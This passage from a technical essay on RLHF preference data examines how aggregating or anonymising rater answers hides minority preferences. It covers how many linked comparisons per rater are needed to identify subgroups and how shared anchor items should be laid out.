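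| One answer per item, no processing | 74% | 1.05 |
| Majority vote of three raters | 83% | 1.60 |
| Majority vote of five raters | 89% | 2.05 |
| Two raters per item, split items dropped | 89% | 2.09 |

Paying for more raters has made the minority harder to detect. The gap for majority raters alone was only 1.39, so after any of these steps the reward model favours the secular reply more strongly than the majority does. Keeping the individual answers would have shown, for the same money, how often raters disagree on each item.

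### Training without a rater

Even if the team kept all the rater identifiers in the training data, including R-0417's, the standard loss would not use them. Shuffling the identifiers at random among the rows would leave every term in the loss unchanged, so training would produce the same reward model. The identifiers would matter only if the team replaced the shared score *r* with one that could vary between raters or groups.

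The result can look like an improvement on the raters. On about 320 examples, Bai and colleagues agreed slightly more often with their largest reward model than with the crowdworkers. A natural explanation is that the model averages out individual raters' mistakes.

That explanation is reasonable, but a hidden minority would produce the same pattern. In the running example, suppose a researcher shares the majority's tastes. A model that always picks the secular reply agrees with this researcher 80% of the time, while a randomly chosen rater agrees only 64% of the time. If there were no minority, the figures would be 80% and 68%. The model agrees with the researcher more often than a random rater does in both populations, so its higher agreement doesn't show that the disagreement it removed was error.

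### Publishing the data

Publication is the last stage at which the link between raters and their choices can be lost. Xu and colleagues complain that the major preference datasets either have one rater per item or reduce several raters' answers to a consensus label. Some public datasets retain more information, but they differ in what they retain.

| Dataset | What the public record contains | What an analyst can study |
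|---|---|---|
| HH | One choice per comparison, with no rater identifier | Pooled win rates |
| HelpSteer2, first version | Mean of five raters' scores | The average opinion of each response |
| HelpSteer2, updated | Individual raters' scores | How far raters differ on a response |
| MultiPref | Several raters' judgements of the same pair | How often raters differ on a pair |
| DICES | Safety ratings with raters' demographic traits | Differences between known subgroups |
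| PRISM | Choices linked to raters, median 19 each | Differences between people, from short runs of answers |
| Community Alignment | Choices linked to raters, median 67 each | Differences between people, from longer runs of answers |

Releasing individual answers helps, but unless each rater keeps the same ID across responses, an analyst still can't tell whether the same people dissent each time.

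Not everyone thinks this loss is serious. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can recover the true mix of preferences once the identifiers are gone. They instead propose training several weighted reward models, so that the weighted share of models preferring a response matches the share of raters who prefer it. They prove that a fairly small collection can come close to this on average. The number of models needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted mean squared error. They also doubt that stable groups are the right target, since people's preferences shift with context and raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

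This is a good way to stop a language model from always serving the majority, but the collection of reward models needn't resemble the population. On the condolence items, two reward models would match the pooled rate exactly if one always preferred the secular reply, with weight 0.74, and the other always preferred the religious reply, with weight 0.26. But in the population that produced that rate, only 10% of raters lean towards the religious reply, and none of them always chooses it. The method also needs several raters' answers to the same pair to estimate how divided people are, and a project with one rater per item doesn't have them.

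### The case for treating disagreement as error

Developers could reply that they never asked for R-0417's personal taste. OpenAI told its labellers to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted, gave them detailed written rules and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For final evaluations, it told them to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, and described when to make an exception. Two people who apply the same rules to the same responses should reach the same answer. If they don't, at least one has probably misread something, so it makes sense to train them better or average their answers.

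The argument works well for a question with a correct answer, such as whether a summary invents a fact. It's weaker for the bereaved user, whose message gives no clue about their faith. A rater told to infer what this user wants may well fall back on their own preferences. OpenAI even encouraged this with its guiding principle for borderline cases, which was to consider which output the labeller would rather receive from a customer assistant.

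Clearer questions do reduce disagreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared one overall judgement per pair with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. Raters agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall judgement, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Anthropic and Meta also collected these judgements separately. Some of the disagreement on the overall judgement presumably came from raters weighting helpfulness and safety differently, and subgroups could easily differ in those weights. Separate judgements don't record how much helpfulness a rater would give up for safety, so the developer sets that trade-off during training.

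Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, provide better evidence that much disagreement isn't about values. They asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to judge 720 items from HH in two formats. In one, the raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose between the two responses or declared no preference. Each item had the same two raters in both formats.

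Pairs of raters who disagreed about an item in one format mostly didn't disagree about it in the other, although one would expect them to if they wanted different things. The sizes of the disagreement in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.2, and the sets of highly contested items barely overlapped. The question format therefore seems to matter a great deal, and an analyst who found a "subgroup" in one format might not find it in the other.

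However, the same experiment gives weak evidence of persistent disagreement. Each rater judged the same item twice, once in each format, so we can compare how well raters agreed with themselves and with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 between a rater's own two judgments and about 0.40 between different raters using the same format. Changing the format should have made self-agreement harder, though some raters may have remembered their earlier answers. In raw percentages, the difference is small. Raters agreed with themselves 60% of the time and with each other 54% or 59% of the time, depending on the format. Any stable differences between these raters were modest, but they were all computer science students on one course and may not differ much from each other.

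Cleaning the data is tempting because it can raise agreement a lot while removing few items. Dsouza and Kovatchev discarded about an eighth of their items, those on which the two raters were at least three points apart on a five-point preference scale. Agreement about how much better one response was then rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.72, and they conclude that the remaining items are of high quality. But removing the items with the most disagreement always raises agreement, and the improvement would have been just as large if every one of those items had exposed a real difference in values.

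*Diverging Preferences* examined the causes of rater disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Xu and colleagues, summarising its results, report that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. Many of the rest came from vague prompts, or from matters of style on which a person might choose differently next week, so they can't all be attributed to subgroups. Xu and colleagues argue for preserving disagreement on principle, but concede that it remains difficult to separate from error.

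### Money, contracts and AI feedback

Even developers who want to find subgroups have reasons to put it off. Human preference data is expensive, and a second answer on an old prompt improves a reward model less on unfamiliar prompts than an answer on a new one does. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks. Data arrives in weekly batches, and the customer expects to discard much of the early work while the two sides agree on what good labels look like. Vendors plan their workforces weeks ahead, so a team can't easily delay collection while it works out a better design.

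Preference data also ages quickly, because developers prefer to compare responses from the current version of their own model, which are the ones training will need to improve. Anchor items would be most useful to an analyst if they stayed the same for years, but their responses would then come from an increasingly outdated model. The team would be paying for measurement rather than training data, probably out of the same budget.

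Lambert notes that the default terms in vendors' contracts often forbid customers to release the data openly. Privacy is another reason for caution, because an identifier that links thousands of a rater's choices may help someone work out who the rater is.

Many teams now avoid these problems by asking a language model to make the comparisons. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but it's a poor substitute for learning how people differ. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than the study's human raters did, and suggest that the models may lack diversity. A developer could ask a model to judge as a religious rater would, but would then need data from religious people to check whether its judgments were accurate.

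### What companies disclose

Outsiders know much less about recent raters than about those who trained the early chatbots. Chalkidis used ten questions to assess the public documents on six families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen). He asked, for example, how the developer hired raters, what it asked them and whether it published the results. He graded each answer from 0, for no information, to 4, for information that meets the standards of open science.

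Only the early documents for GPT, Claude and Llama did well. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described the labellers' nationalities, ages and education, but Chalkidis found no further information about hiring for GPT-4 or its successors. Anthropic said in its Claude 3 and Claude 4 documents that it uses several data-work platforms, but did not describe the people on them. For Gemma and Qwen, he found nothing about how the companies chose their raters. Of the six families' developers, only Anthropic had released preference data from the project itself, although OpenAI had published about 179,000 comparisons of summaries from earlier research.

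Xu and colleagues cite this survey as showing that disclosure virtually stopped after 2022. The survey supports a slightly later date, since it includes Meta's July 2023 report on Llama 2 among the informative early documents. Even that report left out the number of raters and their demographics.

Chalkidis thinks companies disclose little about human feedback mainly for reasons other than secrecy. They have turned their attention to reasoning and to models that use tools, and may have little new to report. They also rely more on AI-generated data, which Meta acknowledged made up most of Llama 3's post-training data. His survey covers only public documents up to September 2025 and leaves out several developers, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

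Academic researchers have moved in the opposite direction. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The extraction agreed with a human-checked sample about as well as human annotators agreed with each other. Reporting improved over the period, but had gaps. Papers often said how they recruited annotators and how much material the annotators labelled, but frequently omitted their demographics, training, pay and rate of agreement. These omissions were especially common in studies that used people to evaluate models.

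Most of those tasks had nothing to do with RLHF, so the comparison with AI companies is loose. A paper can also describe its annotators in detail and still publish a file that doesn't show which answers came from the same person. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

A company may nonetheless keep far more than it publishes. OpenAI needed to know which labeller had made each comparison to divide its labellers into five groups and test reward models on them. Anthropic needed the same information to find its 20 most prolific workers. Both companies therefore had rater identifiers in 2022. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they still store these identifiers, how many raters now judge the same item, or what share of the comparisons behind their latest models came from people.

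## How many comparisons does each rater need to make?

The number of comparisons each rater needs to make depends on what the company wants to learn. Two per rater are enough to show that raters differ in a lasting way, provided the answers are linked to the person who gave them. Estimating the sizes and preferences of two groups takes at least three per rater, and identifying a particular rater's group can take from a handful to several dozen.

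### Two comparisons show that raters differ

In the running example, a rater's answers to two anchor items had a covariance of 0.13 when choices scored +1 or −1. Scoring a secular choice as 1 and a religious choice as 0 makes it a quarter as large:

$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times (0.8 - 0.2)^2 = 0.0324$$

where 0.1 and 0.9 are the groups' shares and the bracket holds the gap between their tastes. Dividing by the variance of a single answer, 0.74 × 0.26, gives a correlation of about 0.17. If all raters were alike, the correlation would be zero.

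Detecting a correlation ρ takes roughly (1.96 + 0.84)²/ρ² raters, for a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real correlation 80% of the time. Here that is about 275 raters, or 550 comparisons.

Milder disagreement is much harder to detect. If the majority chose the secular reply 60% of the time and the minority 40%, the correlation would fall to 0.015, and the same test would need about 36,000 raters. If each rater gave ten answers, about 800 raters would be enough, because ten answers from one person contain 45 pairs.

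### A third comparison helps to size the groups

The even split between groups at 92% and 56% is one of many two-group populations that give the same two-answer data as the running example. The table shows some of them, including the two extremes.

| Share of raters in the less secular group | That group's rate of secular choices | The other group's rate | Chance that two answers are both secular | Chance that three answers are all secular |
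|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 0% | 78.4% | 58% | 45.5% |
| 10% (running example) | 20% | 80% | 58% | 46.2% |
| 20% | 38% | 83% | 58% | 46.8% |
| 50% | 56% | 92% | 58% | 47.7% |
| 67.6% | 61.5% | 100% | 58% | 48.2% |

With only two answers per rater, the analyst can't tell whether the less secular group is a small minority or two thirds of the population. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) describes how the likelihood, which measures how well each candidate population explains the data, then has a long ridge of almost equally good answers. Adding more raters doesn't shrink the ridge to a point.

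A third answer separates the rows. Blischke (1962), in *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*, constructed estimators for this kind of problem. Let *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ be the chances that one, two and three answers from the same rater are all secular. If *p* and *q* are the two groups' rates, then

$$p + q = \frac{m_3 - m_1 m_2}{m_2 - m_1^2}, \qquad pq = (p+q)\,m_1 - m_2$$

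In the running example, the three chances are 0.74, 0.58 and 0.4616. From these, the two groups' rates add up to 1 and multiply to 0.16, so they must be 0.8 and 0.2. Since the overall rate is 74%, the minority must be 10% of raters.

The first formula divides by the covariance, 0.0324, and dividing by such a small number magnifies errors. If the estimate of *m*₃ were one percentage point too high and the other two were exact, the analyst would infer a minority of 29% that chose the secular reply 45% of the time. That minority is nearly three times the true size and has almost no lean. With 1,000 raters making three comparisons each, the standard error of the minority's estimated share is about 3.2 percentage points, so a typical 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%. If the analyst knew each rater's group, the standard error would be under one point.

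### The threshold rises with the number of groups

The running example has two groups, but a real population might have more. If the anchor items are interchangeable, only the number of secular answers each rater gives matters. With *n* answers per rater, this number has *n* + 1 possible values. Their probabilities must add to one, so the data provide *n* independent numbers. A population of *K* groups has *K* unknown rates and *K* − 1 unknown sizes, so the analyst needs at least 2*K* − 1 answers per rater.

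To identify *K* subgroups, 2*K* − 1 answers per rater are necessary and sufficient, a result that goes back to Teicher's *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (1963) and is restated in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021). Vandermeulen and Scott prove in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) that the same number is enough for any kind of answer, including ratings and free text. They also show that for every *K* there is some population whose subgroups can't be identified with one fewer answer per rater.

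Vandermeulen and Scott's definition of identifiability compares the true population only with others that have the same number of groups or fewer. Three answers per rater therefore determine the two groups uniquely if the analyst already knows that there are no more than two, but a population with three groups might fit the same data equally well. Vandermeulen and Scott also warn that some techniques split each unit's data into pairs or triplets before analysis, which may significantly limit what can be learned. A team with twenty linked answers per rater should therefore analyse all twenty together.

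#### Different items can lower the threshold

Most items are not interchangeable. One might contrast a secular condolence with a religious one, and another a blunt answer with a tactful one. The pattern of a rater's answers then carries more information than a count of how often they chose the first option. A rater who chooses the religious and blunt replies has the same count as one who chooses the secular and tactful replies, but their preferences differ. Five two-way items have 32 possible answer patterns but only six possible counts.

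Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, show that this lowers the requirement to at most 2⌈log₂ *K*⌉ + 1 items (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up) for nearly every population, if *K* groups answer the same set of distinct two-way items. The exceptions have probability zero when group sizes and rates are chosen at random.

The proof sorts the items into three bundles and treats each bundle as one question with several possible answers. With four groups and five items, two bundles contain two items each and have four possible answer patterns, while the third contains one item and has two. An older theorem by Joseph Kruskal guarantees a unique solution if these numbers, each capped at the number of groups *K*, add up to at least 2*K* + 2. Here they add up to 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, the minimum required for four groups.

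The same argument works for rating scales, except that the base of the logarithm is the number of points on the scale. The table compares the numbers of answers per rater.

| Number of groups | Interchangeable two-way items | Distinct two-way items | Distinct items on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| 16 | 31 | 9 | 5 |

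By the same formula, three answers on an eight-point preference scale could be enough to tell eight groups apart, while three two-way choices can separate only two groups.

The figures for distinct items don't apply to interchangeable ones, which is why four groups need seven interchangeable items and not five. Allman and colleagues also assume that the number of groups is known and that a rater's answers are independent of each other once the group is fixed. Going below the threshold can be risky even when the equations appear to outnumber the unknowns. Three groups answering four two-way items have 14 unknowns, and the 16 answer patterns supply 15 independent numbers. Even so, Leo Goodman discovered that infinitely many populations fit the data, because some of the equations repeat information in the others.

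All of these thresholds also assume unlimited raters. They are minimums for a method to have any chance of working, and a team that wants precise estimates from a realistic number of raters should collect considerably more comparisons from each rater.

### Assigning one rater to a group

Suppose the analyst now knows the exact make-up of the population and wants to know which group R-0417 belongs to. Before any answers arrive, the odds that R-0417 belongs to the minority are 1 to 9. A minority rater is four times as likely as a majority rater to choose the religious reply (0.8 against 0.2), so each religious choice multiplies those odds by four and each secular choice divides them by four.

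It is easy to recognise the majority. After one secular choice, the chance that a rater belongs to the majority is already 97%. To be equally sure that somebody is in the minority, the analyst has to overcome the initial odds and then reach odds of about 32 to 1 in the other direction. If minority raters choose the religious reply with probability *p* and majority raters with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, a typical minority rater gets there after about

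$$n \approx \frac{\ln(32.3 \times 9)}{(p - q)\,\ln(p/q)}$$

comparisons. The formula gives about 7 for rates of 0.8 and 0.2, about 17 for 0.7 and 0.3, and about 70 for 0.6 and 0.4.

Those figures describe a typical minority rater, but many minority raters will be less clear-cut. The next table shows what the analyst would see if 1,000 raters each judged seven anchor items.

| Religious choices out of seven | Majority raters | Minority raters | Chance that such a rater is in the minority |
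|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | fewer than 1 | 58 | over 99% |
| 5 | 4 | 28 | 88% |
| 4 | 26 | 11 | 31% |
| 3 | 103 | 3 | 3% |
| 0 to 2 | 767 | fewer than 1 | under 1% |

Only 58 of the 100 minority raters pass the 97% mark. If R-0417 chose the religious reply five times out of seven, the analyst could be 88% sure, which may be good enough for some purposes. To get 90% of minority raters past the mark, the team would need 13 comparisons from each.

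If every comparison offered the same contrast, PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per rater would be plenty for the running example. For groups at 60% and 40%, 19 would be far too few, and even Community Alignment's median of 67 would fall slightly short. But these totals include comparisons on every subject. Judging 13 condolences would take up about a fifth of a typical rater's comparisons in Community Alignment and about two thirds in PRISM. Comparisons on other subjects also help if the same groups disagree about those subjects, since each comparison shifts the odds by its own factor.

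### How expectation-maximisation sorts raters

In practice the analyst knows neither the groups' rates nor which raters belong to each group, though either would be easy to estimate given the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between assigning raters to groups and estimating the groups' rates.

In the expectation step, the algorithm uses its current guess to calculate the chance that each rater belongs to each group. If η_k is the current share of group *k*, the chance for rater *i* is

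$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice}_{ij})}$$

where the product runs over all of the rater's comparisons. This is the calculation from the last few paragraphs with estimated rates in place of known ones. In the maximisation step, the algorithm re-estimates each group's share as the average of these chances. It then re-estimates each group's tastes from everyone's answers, counting a rater who is 93% likely to belong to the group as 93% of a member.

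Suppose an analyst applies EM to a very large number of raters from the running example, each with seven answers. The analyst first guesses that there are two equal groups, the first choosing the secular reply 70% of the time and the second 30%. Under that guess, a rater like R-0417, with five religious choices out of seven, has a 93% chance of being in the second group. After one round, the estimated size of the second group is 17% of raters, and the estimated rates of choosing the secular reply are 82% for the first group and 36% for the second. After two rounds, the second group's estimated size falls to 15% and its rate to 32%. Further rounds move these two estimates towards their true values of 10% and 20%.

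Chidambaram and colleagues use EM to tune a separate language model for each group of raters. Each group's model supplies the choice probabilities in the formula. In every maximisation step, the algorithm tunes that model on all the comparisons, weighting each one by the probability that its rater belongs to the group. The developer chooses the number of groups.

With one anchor item per rater and the same starting guess, EM stops after one round and returns a 60% group that chooses the secular reply 87% of the time and a 40% group that does so 55% of the time. These figures fit the overall rate of 74% perfectly, but they come entirely from the starting guess. Running EM from several starting points is a sensible check, since the results will differ if the data can't determine the groups.

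#### What a guarantee of correct clustering requires

EM can also get stuck on a poor solution, so some researchers have looked for methods with a provable success rate. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) studies raters who compare random pairs from a shared list of options, such as films. For each rater, its algorithm scores each option by subtracting the option's losses from its wins. It groups raters with similar scores, then fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group.

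The counts work better than the raw comparisons because they are less noisy. With 100 options there are 4,950 possible pairs, so two raters who each judge a few dozen may have hardly any pairs in common, but they are much more likely to have judged some of the same options.

Wu and colleagues prove that this method correctly groups nearly all raters if each one makes enough comparisons. When the numbers of raters and options are similar, the number needed per rater grows with the square of the number of groups, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from two groups to four therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons each rater must make.

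However, the theorem is no use for choosing the number of comparisons. For two groups, 1,000 raters and 100 options, its condition requires about 225,000 comparisons from each rater, though there are only 4,950 different pairs to judge. The method may work with far fewer, and the requirement is probably this high because the proof is conservative. The theorem also assumes that the groups are equal in size and their tastes are randomly generated, so its guarantee doesn't cover a 10% minority.

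The researchers also show that misplacing a few raters does little harm to the estimate of what a group wants, which is reassuring for an auditor. The algorithm uses largely separate samples of comparisons to form the groups and to estimate their scores. Analysts of rater data could do the same, because sorting raters by their answers and then measuring the groups on those same answers will exaggerate the differences.

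### When there are no groups to find

Suppose each rater has their own probability of choosing the secular reply, and these probabilities vary smoothly across the population with a single peak near 90%. A beta distribution with parameters 3.65 and 1.28 has this shape and the same average and covariance as the running example. If an analyst collects three answers per rater and fits a two-group model, the model will fit perfectly even though the population doesn't contain two groups. It will put 68% of raters in a group that chooses the secular reply 86% of the time and 32% in a group that chooses it 48% of the time.

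More answers per rater would expose that mistake, but a model with more groups could then fit just as well. By a standard result about moments, *K* groups can exactly reproduce the data from any smooth population if each rater gives 2*K* − 1 interchangeable answers, so ten invented groups could perfectly fit 19 answers per rater. Common rules for choosing the number of groups penalise extra ones, which helps with small samples. With a smooth population, though, these rules tend to select more groups as the number of raters grows, because a large sample reveals even slight errors in the fit.

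Plotting the raters' answers is a useful check, but it can miss real groups when each rater gives only a few answers. In the running example with three answers per rater, 6% of raters make no secular choices, 12% make one, 36% make two and 46% make three, so the plot shows no second peak. With seven answers, a small second peak appears at one secular choice. The five-country survey behind *Cultivating Pluralism* had 20 answers per person and found a single peak. Twenty answers should be enough to reveal a split as sharp as the one in the running example if the items measured it, but a milder split could still produce a single peak.

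A more cautious option is to give each rater a position on one or more continuous scales. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) describes each item by *d* features and each rater by an ideal point, the combination of features that the rater would like best. Raters prefer whichever item is closer to their ideal point. All raters share the same measure of distance, which determines how much each feature counts.

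Learning an ideal point takes at least *d* comparisons from each rater. The shared measure of distance has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 unknowns, but all the raters can contribute to learning it. With ten features (*d* = 10), a single rater would need at least 65 comparisons to determine both. With 1,000 raters, the 55 comparisons for the shared measure are split among them, so the average falls to just over ten each. These minimums assume that raters report exactly how much closer one option is than the other. Real raters only report which one they prefer, and sometimes inconsistently, so the true requirement is higher.

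### What linked answers add to training

A developer who wants one model for everybody may not need to sort raters at all. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* considers a developer who wants to maximise the average of all raters' scores. This is impossible with anonymous comparisons, and the paper examines what different amounts of information about raters would add. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a language model on comparisons without first training a separate reward model.

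Two linked comparisons per rater allow an approximate correction. When raters differ, the pooled win rate is usually closer to 50% than the average score difference would suggest. If *h* is that average difference and *V* is its variance between raters, then

$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Standard DPO ignores the second term. The researchers estimate *V* by training a model to predict how often the same person makes both of two given choices. This doesn't require discrete groups, so it would also suit a smooth population.

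In a small simulation with three equally common types of rater, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise in the middle. The corrected version favoured two options on either side, which had the highest average scores. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought it even closer to the best policy.

However, the formula is reliable only when raters' score differences are close together. In the running example, the true average puts the secular reply 1.11 points ahead, and ordinary training on pooled data gives 1.05. Applying the correction to that item type gives about 1.39, which is less accurate and almost exactly the score difference for the majority alone.

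At the other extreme, a developer could collect an answer from every type of rater on every pair. If the types are equally common and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the unanimous answers are enough to recover the best policy. The odds of everyone picking A rather than everyone picking B equal *e* to the power of the sum of the types' score differences, which is the average difference multiplied by the number of types. The researchers prove that with more than three types, any direct training loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree. If four types each picked either response half the time, the developer would discard seven eighths of the pairs.

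The researchers tested the unanimous-answer method by tuning Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on HH prompts. Simulated raters preferred long, short or medium-length text. The ordinary method used one answer from a random type of rater for each pair of responses. With the unanimous-answer method, agreement with the true average preference rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct training. But for each pair, the researchers discarded disagreements and kept drawing simulated answers until all three types agreed. A developer with real raters would have to pay for all the extra answers.

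The researchers suggest a less wasteful alternative for developers who know each rater's type or have enough of each rater's comparisons to infer it. These developers would train a separate reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the comparisons before tuning a single language model. This uses the disagreements as well as the unanimous answers.

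## Which items should raters share, and what should those items contrast?

A rater identifier links R-0417's answers to each other. To interpret them, an analyst also needs to know what other people would have chosen on the same items.

Suppose R-0417 writes ten prompts about prayer and picks the religious reply nine times, while another rater writes ten prompts about funeral arrangements and picks it twice. R-0417 may be the more religious of the two, or prompts about prayer may lead almost everyone to pick the religious reply. A simple model gives each rater *i* a tendency θ and each item *j* a pull *b* towards the religious reply:

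$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i + b_j$$

If nobody else judged R-0417's items, the analyst can add 2 to R-0417's θ and subtract 2 from each item's *b* without changing any predicted probability. Collecting more prompts from R-0417 alone wouldn't separate θ from *b*. Sharing an item with other raters helps because changing its *b* then changes their predictions too.

This ambiguity affects real analyses. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) tuned a small language model on PRISM and measured how much more probable the model made preferred responses than rejected ones. This margin varied a good deal with raters' education and tended to be lower for education groups that supplied few comparisons. The model could be serving those groups badly. But PRISM has only one rater per prompt, so the margins may differ because people with different educations asked about different things.

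One way around the problem is to assign each rater items at random from a single pool, so that differences between prompts average out over many items. This only works if the team supplies the prompts, and the analyst still needs to know which response in each pair is the religious one before adding up a rater's choices.

The other option is to use a model that predicts from an item's text how people in general will respond to it. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* uses an automated essay scorer to connect exams that have no candidates or raters in common. In preference data, such a model would have to predict how people in general respond to prompts about prayer. If it got those prompts wrong, the error would look like a difference between the people who write them and everyone else.

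### Three layouts

The simplest way to share items is for every rater to judge every item, which statisticians call a crossed design.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

An anchor block is a small set of items that everyone judges. Each rater spends the remaining answers on individual items.

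| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | |
| Rater B | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Rater C | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Rater D | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |

In a chain, each rater shares some items with the previous rater and some with the next. Here the last rater also shares two items with the first, which closes the chain into a ring.

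| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Rater B | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Rater C | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater D | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |

*There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used this ring with 99 listeners, who each rated four pieces of music. The design follows a principle from the measurement specialists John Linacre and Benjamin Wright, who argued that judges need not all rate every item, as long as the ratings connect all the judges and items, directly or through others.

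The table below compares the layouts for 99 raters who each give four answers. The last column is based on a model in which an answer is the sum of a rater's tendency, an item's pull and independent error. Its values are scaled so that the error for neighbours in the ring is 1.

| Layout | Different items | Raters per item | Error when comparing two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 4 | 99 | 0.7 |
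| Anchor block of two | 200 | 99 for each anchor, 1 for the rest | 1 |
| Ring | 198 | 2 | 1 to 5 |

Comparing raters on opposite sides of the ring means adding up dozens of small comparisons, each with its own error. The anchor block covers about as many items and compares any two raters as accurately as the ring compares neighbours. The ring makes sense for the music study, which aimed to learn about the music, because it gives every piece a second rating.

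The anchor block has another advantage for finding subgroups. An analyst wants to know whether the people who pick the religious reply on one item also pick the blunt reply on another. At most two people judge any given pair of items in the ring, whereas all 99 judge both anchors. Allman and colleagues also assumed that everyone answers the same items when they proved their thresholds for distinct items. A block of two is too small, though, because separating even two groups takes three linked answers.

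Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) show in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* how to estimate each rater's pattern of errors from the items that pairs of raters have both labelled. They suggest distributing items so that every pair of raters has some in common, which an anchor block does automatically. However, their model assumes that each item has one correct label, so it would treat a minority's taste as errors.

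#### When the network breaks

Suppose a company hires one team in Brazil and another in France and gives each a separate set of items. The analyst can compare raters within each team. But raising θ for all the French raters and lowering *b* for all their items by the same amount changes no predictions, so the data can't show whether the French raters are more religious than the Brazilians.

Giving both teams one common item technically connects the network, but the comparison between countries then depends entirely on that item. If its religious reply sounds stiff in French, the French team will look more secular than it is.

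### How many shared items are enough?

Exam boards face the same problem when different candidates sit different papers. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) lists several designs for putting the results on one scale. In one, both groups answer a common set of anchor questions in addition to their own paper. The anchor questions show how much of the difference in marks comes from the candidates and how much from the papers.

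Exams marked by human raters are the closest parallel, since raters can be harsh or lenient. In *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, Uto (2020) notes that Linacre recommended at least five common raters and five common tasks but gave no basis for the numbers. Uto therefore simulated pairs of exams, and in the main condition the second exam's candidates were on average half a standard deviation weaker than the first's. He fixed the values of the shared raters and tasks at their estimates from the first exam, estimated everything else, and compared the error with the error when both exams drew from the same population and needed no linking. In small exams, one or two common raters and tasks could be enough.

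Other evidence is mixed. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns on the stability of students' score adjustments*, a study of examiners in clinical exams, cites guidance that as little as 7% of the data needs to be shared, but calls the support for that guidance very sparse. In one simulation it reviews, estimates were almost identical whether there were three, six or eight shared performances per examiner. In another study, the estimates got steadily worse as the number fell. For written tests, Ricker and von Davier (2007), in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results in a Nonequivalent Groups Design*, found that bias tended to grow as the anchor got shorter.

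Seven per cent would be about one comparison for a typical rater in PRISM and five in Community Alignment. I would treat these figures as a minimum, because the exam models estimate only one number per rater, severity, and a few shared items may be enough for that. Describing the preferences of a subgroup that favours religious replies and blunt ones takes at least two numbers, so the shared items have to cover both contrasts.

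Exam research supports that last point. *Linking Composite Scores* (Lin, Dorans and Weeks, 2016) studied tests that cover several abilities and concluded that an inadequate anchor is likely to add bias. *The Use of Two Anchors in Nonequivalent Groups With Anchor Test Equating* (Moses, Deng and Zhang, 2010) describes a recurring concern that a single anchor misleads when the groups are extremely different, or when the anchor only weakly measures what the tests measure. One proposed remedy is to use more than one anchor.

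### DICES, where everyone judged everything

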